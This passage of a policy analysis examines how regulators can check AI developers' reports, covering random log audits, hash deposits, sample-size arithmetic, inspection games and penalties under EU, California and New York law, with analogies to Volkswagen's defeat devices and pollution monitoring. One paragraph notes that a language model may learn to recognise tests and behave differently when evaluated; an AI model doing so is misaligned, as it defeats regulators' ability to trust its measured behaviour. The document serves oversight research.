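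A rule against taking data need not forbid regulators from looking at some of it, so spot audits can be compatible with query-only oversight even though they seem to contradict it. The developer also has less reason to refuse when regulators ask to see fewer records. Reading 165 of the 10 million conversations exposes at most 165 users, and no copy has to leave the building.

In the simplest arrangement, an inspector reads the chosen conversations at the developer's office, on a computer that stays there, and leaves with only a tally. The developer could show doctored text, so the inspector should also check each conversation against the hash tree that the developer deposited earlier. If the developer put users' names and account numbers into the tree as separate entries, it could prove that the text was genuine without revealing those details.

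A third party sworn to secrecy could read the records instead and report only the number of errors. This keeps officials from seeing private conversations, but the regulator must rely on the third party's judgement, and it matters who pays them.

The records could also stay inside a secure enclave, where a program that both sides have approved opens the sample and releases the tally. If a classifier judges the conversations, no person has to read them. But classifiers can miss many cases, as Llama Guard 3 did, so a regulator would probably want a person to read the text on a screen connected to the enclave.

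### Drawing the sample

Random numbers from a source that neither the developer nor the regulator controls should determine which records the auditor sees. The developer must not choose them. OpenAI selected the first transcripts it gave to the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and that set was badly incomplete. The regulator should not pick records by hand either, because an official could go looking for a particular person's conversations.

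The draw must also come after the developer has finalized its records. If the developer is still compiling its numbered list when the regulator announces that it will open records 17 and 2,408, the developer can put harmless conversations in those positions. It can't do this if it has already deposited a hash of the list.

US election officials follow the same order when they check machine counts against a random sample of paper ballots. The Washington Administrative Code (*WAC 434-261-116*) requires counties that use one common type of audit to submit a ballot manifest, a list of where they keep their ballots, by the sixth day after the election. On the seventh day, state officials hold a public meeting to choose a random seed. Software turns the seed into a list of ballots to inspect, and anyone who enters the same seed gets the same list. In Colorado, officials hold a public live stream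 where they roll a ten-sided die for each of the seed's 20 or more digits, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2022). An AI regulator could choose its seed the same way, or agree in advance to use whatever number a public beacon publishes at noon on a certain day.

Paper ballots have one advantage over AI logs as audit evidence. Voters mark the ballots, so they are independent of the counting machine, whereas the developer's own software writes its logs.

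After the draw, the developer might claim to have lost an inconvenient record. Some evidence suggests that organisations lose data when it suits them. In the US, local governments run many of the air pollution monitors that regulators use to judge them. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down just when local governments were warning of bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

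The regulator should count a missing record as an error unless the developer can explain it. If users lawfully erase one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 165 has about a 15% chance of including at least one erased conversation, so one missing record would be weak evidence of wrongdoing. Three would be very unlikely from lawful erasure alone. If the developer had deleted the text of 360 flagged conversations after depositing their hashes, the sample would contain about three of them.

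### How many records to open

Before the draw, the developer should list the 40 conversations it counted. Otherwise, whenever the auditor found forbidden help, the developer could say that conversation was one of the 40. Asking for the list might also expose an honest mistake, because an analyst who had typed 40 instead of 400 would produce a list of 400.

The auditor then looks for conversations that contain forbidden help but are not on the list. Suppose there are *N* records, of which *h* are hidden cases, and the auditor opens *n* at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − *h*/*N* of not being a hidden case, so the chance that the auditor misses every hidden case is about

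(1 − *h*/*N*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs this to be 0.05 or less, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *h*/*N*).

When hidden cases are rare, *n* is close to 3 × *N*/*h*. In the invented example, 360 (1.8%) of the 20,000 flagged conversations are hidden cases, so *n* is −2.996 / −0.01816, or about 165.

| Where the auditor draws the sample | Hidden cases | Records to open for a 95% chance | Reading time at a minute each |
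|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 flagged conversations | 360 | About 165 | Under 3 hours |
| 20,000 flagged conversations | 36 | About 1,600 | About 27 hours |
| All 10 million conversations | 360 | About 83,000 | About 1,400 hours |

The number of records needed depends almost entirely on how rare the hidden cases are, and hardly at all on the size of the archive. If the developer had ten times as many flagged conversations and ten times as many hidden cases, 165 records would still be enough.

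The 95% figure is a choice that leaves a 5% chance of missing every hidden case. The Colorado Secretary of State's election rules similarly set 5% as the highest risk officials may accept in one type of audit of a statewide contest.

In a spot audit, the auditor doesn't need to guess how the developer arrived at 40. The narrow definition of "help", the nine-day search and the 18,000 unread conversations would each leave about 360 bad conversations off the list, and the auditor would probably catch any of these errors by opening the same 165 records. But an audit cannot find conversations that the developer deleted before depositing the hashes, or never saved.

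One confirmed hidden case proves that 40 is too low, but it is little help in estimating the true number. A typical sample of 165 records would contain three hidden cases, which is consistent with a total of anywhere from under 100 to over 1,000 hidden cases. For a decent estimate, an auditor could open 2,000 records, find about 36 hidden cases and put the total at 360, give or take 110.

A clean sample also doesn't prove that 40 is exactly right. A developer that hid only 36 cases would pass an audit of 165 records about three times in four.

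Readers also make mistakes. If a reader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred, a sample of 165 would produce at least one false alarm about 81% of the time, even if the developer had counted perfectly. A second person should therefore read any conversation the first reader flags, without knowing the first verdict, and the developer should have a chance to contest the result.

When an audit finds confirmed errors, the regulator can open more records. Colorado election officials may order further rounds or a full hand count after seeing the first results, according to Verified Voting, which tracks election rules. In the invented case, the regulator could go from 165 records to 2,000, and then to all 20,000 if the developer still disputed the total.

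### Using a second filter

A sample of 165 is enough only if the developer's own filter has flagged the hidden cases. Suppose the developer tuned the filter badly, or deliberately weakened it, so that it flagged only 40 of the 400 bad conversations. The developer could then truthfully report that 40 flagged conversations contained forbidden help. No sample from the flagged set would reveal the other 360, so the auditor would again have to open about 83,000 records.

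The regulator can reduce the number of records an auditor must open by choosing a second filter. The developer runs it on all 10 million logs, preferably on an attested machine, and lists the conversations that the second filter flagged and its own did not. Suppose this list contains 50,000 conversations, including 180 of the 360 hidden cases. An auditor who opened about 830 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden case, and could read those 830 in 14 hours.

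The second filter doesn't have to be very good. This one misses half of the bad conversations and flags more than 250 harmless ones for every bad one, yet it makes the auditor's job a hundred times smaller. The regulator should keep the filter secret until the developer has deposited the hashes. Otherwise the developer could run it first and delete whatever it flagged.

The overlap between the filters also gives a rough estimate of the total number of bad conversations, by a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked. Suppose the developer's filter flagged 40 bad conversations, and the second filter flags 200, including 20 of those 40. The second filter seems to catch about half of the bad conversations, so the total should be about 200 / 0.5 = 400. The auditor would need a larger sample to estimate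 the second filter's 200.

This calculation assumes that the second filter is equally likely to catch conversations the first filter caught and conversations it missed. Both filters will probably miss some of the same conversations, such as those in coded language or less common languages, and the estimate will then be too low. The regulator can make the filters less alike, for example by scanning the model's replies if the developer's filter scans users' requests.

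Opening some conversations that neither filter flagged is also worthwhile, but it can detect only a large failure. If an auditor opened 3,000 and found nothing wrong, the rest could still include nearly 10,000 bad conversations.

### Cleaner air on inspection days

Surprise matters most when a regulator checks something that the developer can change, such as whether a filter is switched on today. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) measured how people respond when they know the inspection dates. Many US monitoring sites sample fine particles in the air only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou used satellite images to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013.

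On average, the air contained 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit. When a county had recently been well below the limit, there was no detectable gap.

It is hard to think of an innocent reason for pollution to fall every sixth day, and Zou also ruled out several possible explanations. There was no gap near sites that sampled every day, or near more than 800 monitors for other pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. After 490 of the sites closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days.

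Local governments seem to have been involved. On monitoring days, they were about 10% more likely to begin an air quality warning, during which they ask residents to drive less and save energy. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so most of the gap must have other causes.

A regulator that tests an AI product on the first Monday of every quarter should expect it to behave unusually well on those days. Random dates would help if they stayed secret. Zou doubts that a random calendar drawn up at the start of the year would stay secret, because local governments might pass it on to polluters. More frequent checks also help. Where sites took samples every third day, Zou found no significant gap in pollution on average between sampled and unsampled days, although some sites showed signs of gaming.

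Spot audits of logs can work better than the comparison with air pollution suggests, because an auditor can draw conversations from every day of the quarter after it has ended. A ground monitor cannot go back and sample yesterday's air. If the developer deposited hashes each night, it had to behave well every day or risk leaving evidence.

The comparison may overstate how well live tests work. Zou found large gaps in areas with many makers of wood products, which usually have spare capacity and can move production to another day. Doing the same would be expensive for power stations that run around the clock. An AI developer could switch to a stricter filter in minutes, so it could probably exploit a predictable test more easily than any factory.

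### What Danish taxpayers declared

Audits are most useful for figures that nobody else reports. The best evidence comes from a Danish experiment described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Random selection let the researchers measure the effects of the audits and letters without worrying that the authority had targeted people who already looked suspicious.

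In the study, people evaded almost no tax on income that employers, banks and other third parties reported to the authority, but a substantial amount on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

Almost everything an AI developer tells a regulator is like self-reported income, in that there are no outside records to check it against. Where outside records do exist, such as business customers' token bills, the regulator can compare them with the developer's figures and save its spot audits for the rest. In the invented case, the regulator would draw more of the sample from the developer's own chat app, for which such records are scarce.

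The analogy has limits. A Danish employer routinely reports an exact sum for each worker, which the tax authority can check against the worker's tax return. A business customer may keep every reply it received from a model, but somebody would still have to judge which replies contained forbidden help. The experiment also studied individuals, and a large company with a legal department may react differently to a threatening letter.

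A regulator could plausibly audit every AI developer, since the European Commission sent its first formal requests under the AI Act to only 30-odd companies. It would then need random selection only for the records inside each company, whereas a tax authority has to choose at random among millions of people. How often the regulator should audit each developer depends partly on the size of the fine.

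### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official tests because the company's engineers had programmed them to recognise the tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first public evidence of this by driving the cars on ordinary roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They rented two diesel cars, got a third from a private owner and fitted them with portable measuring equipment. They drove all three around Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills, and took one on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington state.

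On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. On the official laboratory test, the same two cars emitted roughly half the limit or less. The third car mostly met the limit on the road, except on hilly routes. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. They did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst as Volkswagens.

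The official emissions test follows a published sequence of speeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected this sequence. Otherwise, the software reduced the controls so much that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software in the US.

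California's regulator and the EPA saw the university's results and spent more than 18 months asking Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, employees who knew about the software replied with data and presentations that made the problem look like an innocent technical fault. This was much like query-only oversight, except that the regulators could also test the cars. Without those tests and the road measurements, they would have had little reason to doubt the answers.

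The road study was cheap. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The Department of Justice announced that Volkswagen had agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

The EPA changed its methods within a week of publicly accusing the company in September 2015. Bunker (2015) warned manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, to expect extra tests under normal driving conditions. The agency would test rental cars and cars borrowed from private citizens as well as those manufacturers supplied, according to Autoblog's *EPA message to automakers* (2015). It kept the details of the new tests secret from manufacturers. "They don't need to know," said an EPA official quoted in Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*.

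An AI regulator can copy most of this by testing the public product through ordinary accounts and changing its prompts often. But it cannot rent a model and take it away, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it overnight.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, and investigators could later find the code and the people who had approved it. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Investigators would then find no incriminating code or email, and the developer could honestly deny having cheated.

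A spot audit of logs avoids much of this difficulty because the conversations come from real use. The auditor chooses which ones to open after the model has answered, so neither the model nor the developer could have singled them out in advance.

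## When a false answer pays

In the invented case, an auditor who opened 165 flagged conversations would have a 95% chance of catching the developer that reported 40 instead of 400. A developer deciding whether to lie would also ask how likely an audit was and how much it would lose if caught. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, combined these considerations in one condition. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, breaking a rule pays when

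*G* > *p* × *F*,

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty.

Suppose the true count would lead the regulator to demand changes costing the developer €50 million, so a successful lie would save it that much. The developer's worldwide turnover is €20 billion a year, and under the AI Act the European Commission could fine it at most 3% of that, or €600 million. The lie pays only if the chance of detection is below 50 / 600, or 8.3%. A regulator that audited one answer in ten at random, opening 165 records each time, would catch 9.5% of such lies, just enough to make lying unprofitable on average.

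The result depends heavily on the size of the fine. Ofcom fined the operator of OnlyFans £1.05 million, or roughly €1.2 million, for its wrong answer about age checks. A developer that expected a fine of that size would be nearly €49 million better off by answering falsely, even if it were certain to be caught.

### Fines below the maximum

The 8.3% figure assumes the maximum fine, which regulators rarely impose. In May 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told officials in 2014, once in its merger filing and once in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts. The Commission found that Facebook's staff knew at the time that matching was possible. The maximum fine was 1% of turnover for each of the two statements, or roughly €500 million in all, so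 Facebook paid a little over a fifth of it. The Commission gave Facebook credit for cooperating and left the merger approval in place.

If the hypothetical developer expected to pay the same share of its maximum fine, about €130 million, it would lie unless the chance of detection were above 38%. If it expected to pay less than a twelfth of the maximum, it would lie even if detection were certain. It might also hope to persuade the Commission that it had taken proper care, since the AI Act punishes only intentional or negligent breaches. If it thought this would work half the time, the chance of detection needed to deter it would double.

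A fine is only part of what a company loses, though. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that the securities regulator had pursued for misstating their finances. They estimated that the companies lost over 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations, through lost sales and more expensive financing, as from all the legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost about as much share value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

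The difference probably exists because false accounts hurt the investors a company depends on, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. A false count of forbidden help seems closer to pollution, because the people harmed by malicious code are usually not the developer's customers. Reputation would matter more if the developer had also quoted the figure of 40 to businesses deciding whether to buy its model.

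Losing access to a market could cost far more than a fine. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and that these powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. If the invented developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €1 billion in revenue. The developer might doubt that the Commission would withdraw a model over a letter, since this would also hurt every European business that uses it. If it put the chance at 1%, the threat would add only €10 million to the expected cost of getting caught.

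The person who writes the answer may also have different incentives from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on launching a product on time loses little if the company pays a fine three years later, perhaps after the manager has left. Personal liability reduces this difference. Britain's Online Safety Act lets prosecutors charge a named senior manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent certain information offences by the company. The threat of prosecution could also encourage managers to hedge every sentence or avoid learning awkward facts, so it works best alongside a duty to check.

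### How the regulator and the developer respond to each other

Becker's condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a regulator decides how often to audit, and that decision depends on how often it expects developers to lie. Economists call this an inspection game. Suppose an audit costs the regulator €2 million and catching a lie prevents €40 million of harm to the public. For simplicity, suppose also that an audit always exposes a lie and that the developer then pays the full €600 million. The table shows the results in millions of euros, counting harm to the public as the regulator's loss.

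| | Developer tells the truth | Developer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator audits | Regulator −2, developer 0 | Regulator −2, developer −550 |
| Regulator does not audit | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −40, developer +50 |

No box in the table is stable. If the developer always tells the truth, audits waste money, so the regulator stops auditing. The developer then gains by lying, which makes audits worthwhile again. Once audits are certain, the developer goes back to telling the truth.

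In the only stable outcome, the developer lies at random and the regulator audits at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If the developer lies with probability *q*, an audit is worth its cost when *q* × 40 exceeds 2, so the regulator is indifferent when *q* is 5%. If the regulator audits with probability *a*, the developer is indifferent when *a* × 600 equals 50, so *a* is 8.3%.

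Suppose legislators double the maximum fine to €1.2 billion. The developer becomes indifferent between lying and telling the truth at an audit rate of 4.2%, so the regulator can audit half as often. But the higher fine doesn't change how often the developer lies. That rate stays at 5% because it depends only on what an audit costs the regulator and what the regulator gains by catching a lie. George Tsebelis (1989) made the same argument about crime and policing in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, and criticised researchers who treat the chance of getting caught as if it didn't depend on how people behave.

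The argument describes behavior after both sides have adjusted. A regulator that sets its audit plan once a year would keep auditing at the old rate until its next plan, even if the fine went up, and developers would lie less in the meantime. The argument also assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which is doubtful when the AI Act's enforcement powers are only months old.

Cheaper audits reduce lying in this model. If an audit cost €500,000 instead of €2 million, the developer would lie only 1.25% of the time. This is a reason for regulators to require nightly hash deposits or a standard counting program, even if they seldom use them, since either would make a later audit cheaper.

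### Promising to audit

The regulator can do much better if it commits to audits in advance. Suppose it promises to audit 10% of answers, chosen at random, and the developer believes it. Lying would then gain the developer €50 million but carry an expected fine of €60 million, so the developer tells the truth every time. The audits cost an average of €200,000 per answer. Without the promise, the regulator would lose an average of €2 million per answer, either on an audit or on a 5% chance of €40 million in harm.

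Once every developer tells the truth, audits find nothing but still cost €2 million each, so a regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to break its promise and skip the next one. Developers can foresee this, so announcing audits changes little if the regulator can quietly drop them. A statute that requires the audits is more convincing. Election officials in Colorado, for example, check paper ballots whether or not anyone suspects an error, because state law requires it. An AI regulator could also roll dice in public to choose which answers to audit and publish the results, so that outsiders would notice a skipped audit.

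Higher fines become useful again if the regulator makes a binding promise to audit a share of answers. With a fine of €1.2 billion, it could deter every lie by promising to audit just over 4.2% of answers. If the developer expected to pay only €130 million, the promised rate would have to exceed 38%, at a cost of about €770,000 per answer, still less than €2 million.

### Checking the answers that favour the developer

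A regulator does not have to audit all answers equally. Robert Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a lender who cannot see a borrower's profits without paying for an inspection, which gives the borrower a reason to report low profits and repay less. If the lender must either always or never inspect a given report, the best contract has the borrower repay a fixed sum when profits are high enough, and the lender inspects only when the borrower reports that they are too low.

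An AI developer has an incentive to underreport how many conversations its model gave forbidden help in. The regulator could announce that any developer reporting 300 or more such conversations must make the same €50 million of safety changes, and that it will audit any developer reporting fewer. A developer with 400 gains nothing by reporting 350, because the changes cost the same. If it reports 40, the audit will reveal the false count. The regulator can therefore accept counts of 300 or more without checking them.

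The rule works only if the cost of the changes does not rise with the count. Otherwise, a developer with 400 would report exactly 300. The rule also saves little if most developers truly have low counts, since the regulator would then have to audit nearly all of them. Townsend noted that random inspections could do better than guaranteed ones, and Mookherjee and Png (1989) developed the point in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*. In the invented case, auditing one low answer in ten would be enough to deter false answers at the maximum fine.

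The borrower in this model knows the true profits, whereas a developer may be wrong about its own logs. TikTok's undercount of its parental controls made the company look worse, so a regulator that checked only flattering answers would have missed the error.

### When nobody can check or punish

Sometimes the regulator can neither check the developer's answer nor punish a false one. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such "cheap talk" can convey. Suppose the true count is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The regulator wants restrictions that fit the true count, and the developer wants restrictions that fit a count 100 lower.

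If the regulator took exact figures at face value, a developer with 400 bad conversations would report 300. The regulator would learn to add 100 to every report, and the developer would then report 200. Since no exact figure can stay believable, the developer has to give a vaguer answer to be believed. Suppose it says only whether the count is below or above 700. The regulator treats "below" as 350, the middle of that range, and "above" as 850. A developer with 400 wants to be treated as if it had 300, so it prefers 350 to 850. A developer with 800 wants to be treated as if it had 700, so it prefers 850 to 350. Neither gains by lying, so the regulator learns a little from the answer.

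In general, if *b* is the difference between what the two sides want, as a share of the whole range, the largest number *N* of different messages that can be believed satisfies

2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* < 1.

*N* is 2 when *b* is 0.1 and 7 when *b* is 0.01, so a developer whose interests are close to the regulator's can say much more. When *b* is 0.25 or higher, *N* is 1 and the regulator learns nothing.

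A developer risks least when it gives false answers about its plans. If it promises to call the police within an hour of a theft of its weights, nobody can check the promise until somebody steals them. False answers in the AI Office's informal dialogues may also carry little risk, because the fine for misleading information appears alongside the formal request power and may not cover them. But a developer that expects a later formal request on the same subject would be unwise to contradict itself, so even informal answers carry some risk.

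### Silence as bad news

A developer could also decline to answer. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that silence would not help a seller. In their models, the seller can withhold information but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever it discloses.

Suppose three developers have 40, 400 and 760 bad conversations, and each can prove its count. If all three stay silent, the regulator assumes each has the average, 400, so the developer with 40 gains by proving its count. The average for the two silent developers is then 580, so the developer with 400 proves its count too. The regulator can then infer that the remaining developer has 760.

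This reasoning fails if a developer cannot prove its answer. Stating 40 in a letter proves nothing, but a count might if an attested program produced it from logs whose hashes had been deposited. The reasoning also fails if disclosure would hurt the developer, for example because the proof would reveal a trade secret, since a developer with a good figure might then stay silent too.

Another problem, which Ronald Dye (1985) analyzed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that the developer may not know the answer. Suppose each of the three developers has only an even chance of having counted, and those that have not counted cannot prove it. Developers that know they have 40 or 400 still disclose. But silence now comes mostly from developers that never counted, so the regulator's best guess for a silent developer is 490, and a developer that knows it has 760 is better off saying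 nothing. A legal duty to count would remove the excuse of not having counted.

The regulator must also draw the right conclusion from silence, which people often fail to do. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld information, and the senders took advantage by hiding bad results.

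Legislators can penalize silence and make it easier to notice. The EU can fine a developer just for refusing an information request, as Stan reports. In New York, the amended text of the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact trade secrets and some other material from the safety documents they must publish (New York State Assembly, *A. 9449*). They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can therefore see that something is missing, and the hidden text should still exist if an investigator later gains the power to read it.

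### Leniency for developers that correct themselves

A developer that has already given a false answer can still confess or keep quiet. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed that a regulator can offer a lower fine for confessing without weakening deterrence. If the chance of detection is 10% and the fine is €600 million, a developer that keeps quiet expects to lose €60 million. Suppose the regulator charges €59 million to any developer that confesses before an audit begins. Confessing is now slightly better than keeping quiet, and the regulator learns the truth without paying for an audit. Lying is still unprofitable, because the €59 million fine exceeds the €50 million gain.

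A more generous offer could make it profitable to lie and then confess. If confessing cost only €20 million, a developer could lie, collect its €50 million, confess and keep €30 million. Leniency also has no effect when nobody expects an audit, since a developer that doesn't fear detection would have no reason to pay to confess.

Honest mistakes need different treatment. If an analyst finds a missing zero a month after the letter went out, a €59 million charge would give the company a strong reason to regret checking. The regulator wants developers to recheck their figures, so correcting an honest error should cost almost nothing, but a developer that lied would then call every lie an honest error.

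One solution is to charge for the delay. If the €50 million gain from putting off the safety changes builds up evenly over a year, a false answer earns the developer about €1 million a week. A liar cannot profit by correcting late if the regulator demands the changes as soon as it gets the corrected count and charges somewhat more than €1 million for each week the error stood. An honest developer that corrects its answer within days owes little. Ofcom gave OnlyFans' operator a discount for settling, not for correcting its answer quickly.

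A developer that admits a violation can also face consequences the regulator does not control, such as lawsuits. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, which removes one reason to stay silent, but it leaves other laws in place.

### Penalties in the EU, California and New York

The penalties for a false statement differ greatly among the three laws. The main duties in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives California's penalties, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) gives most of New York's.

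| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements covered | Replies to the Commission's information requests | Statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's own safety framework | The same as California, plus a registration statement |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
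| Maximum for a first violation by the invented developer | €600 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mistakes excused | Those that are neither intentional nor negligent | Those made reasonably and in good faith | Those made reasonably and in good faith |
| Who seeks the penalty | The Commission | The state attorney general, in court | The state attorney general, in court |
| In force | Since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

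If a dollar and a euro are worth the same, the hypothetical developer would have to be fined for 50 violations in California, or 18 in New York, before the fines matched its €50 million gain. Even if detection were certain, fines alone would not make a single lie unprofitable in either state. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage has called SB 53's penalties relatively weak even compared with the EU's, according to Fortune (2025).

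The American ceilings used to be higher. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good faith before they passed SB 53, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York made a similar change after its governor had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The amendment was signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original ceilings were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and that the amendment cut both by 90%. Under New York's original ceilings, three violations would have been enough to cancel the €50 million gain.

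The changes proposed so far would do little to the fines, though more may follow. A 2026 bill in the New York State Legislature would add third-party verification but keep the maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's SB 53, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing. The requests described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) concern monitoring and security. In the EU, the 3% ceiling still applied when the Commission's powers took effect, Stan reported in August.

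The EU sets a lower maximum fine for some false answers. Companies that mislead national authorities, which supervise other kinds of AI system, face fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. For a company with the invented developer's turnover, the maximum would be €200 million, so a lie worth €50 million would pay unless the chance of detection exceeded 25%.

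The laws also cover different false statements. The AI Act's fine for misleading information applies to answers to the Commission, whatever the subject of the request. The two state laws can apply to a false claim in a blog post, but only if it concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework. New York defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer that reported 40 cases of forbidden help instead of 400 might therefore break neither state's law, unless its framework promised to count such cases or the help concerned something like biological weapons.

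New York separately penalizes false information in the registration statement that every large developer must file, which covers matters such as its owners and contact details. After a hearing, the state can charge $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct the information. A daily charge encourages quick corrections, but this one would take 137 years to reach $50 million.

Small fines make little difference if nobody discovers the lie, and critics think SB 53 is also weak at detecting lies. The law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is less critical. It describes SB 53 as a way to let developers design their own safety practices while government bodies verify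 their claims, but it also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate state office will receive incident reports and, every three months or on another agreed schedule, summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must pay that office's costs. In the inspection game, this funding would make developers lie less often if it made the office more willing to check, because how often a developer lies depends on what an audit costs the regulator.

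## Who does the checking and who pays for it

In the inspection game, an audit always exposes a lie, but a real auditor still has to report what they find. If an auditor who depends on the invented developer opens 165 of its flagged conversations and finds three that belong in the count, they may prefer not to report them.

An auditor may depend on the developer for money, access and permission to publish, and solving one of these problems does little about the other two. Money is the most familiar of these. If the developer pays the auditor and can hire someone else next year, the auditor may lose a client by reporting honestly. An auditor who takes no money may still need the developer's permission to come back, because only the developer can provide the logs. Even an auditor willing to report honestly despite these risks can't inform the public if the developer has the right to delete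 passages from the report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about paying for audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off an inaccurate auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was well below the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

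Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. A random half of the plants in each region moved to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
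2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat ones.

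Towards the end, the agency also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these put the plant just below the limit, perhaps because a very low reading would have attracted more attention. Under the new system, such false readings were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely.

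The new rules changed how individual audit firms behaved. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied.

The plants also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

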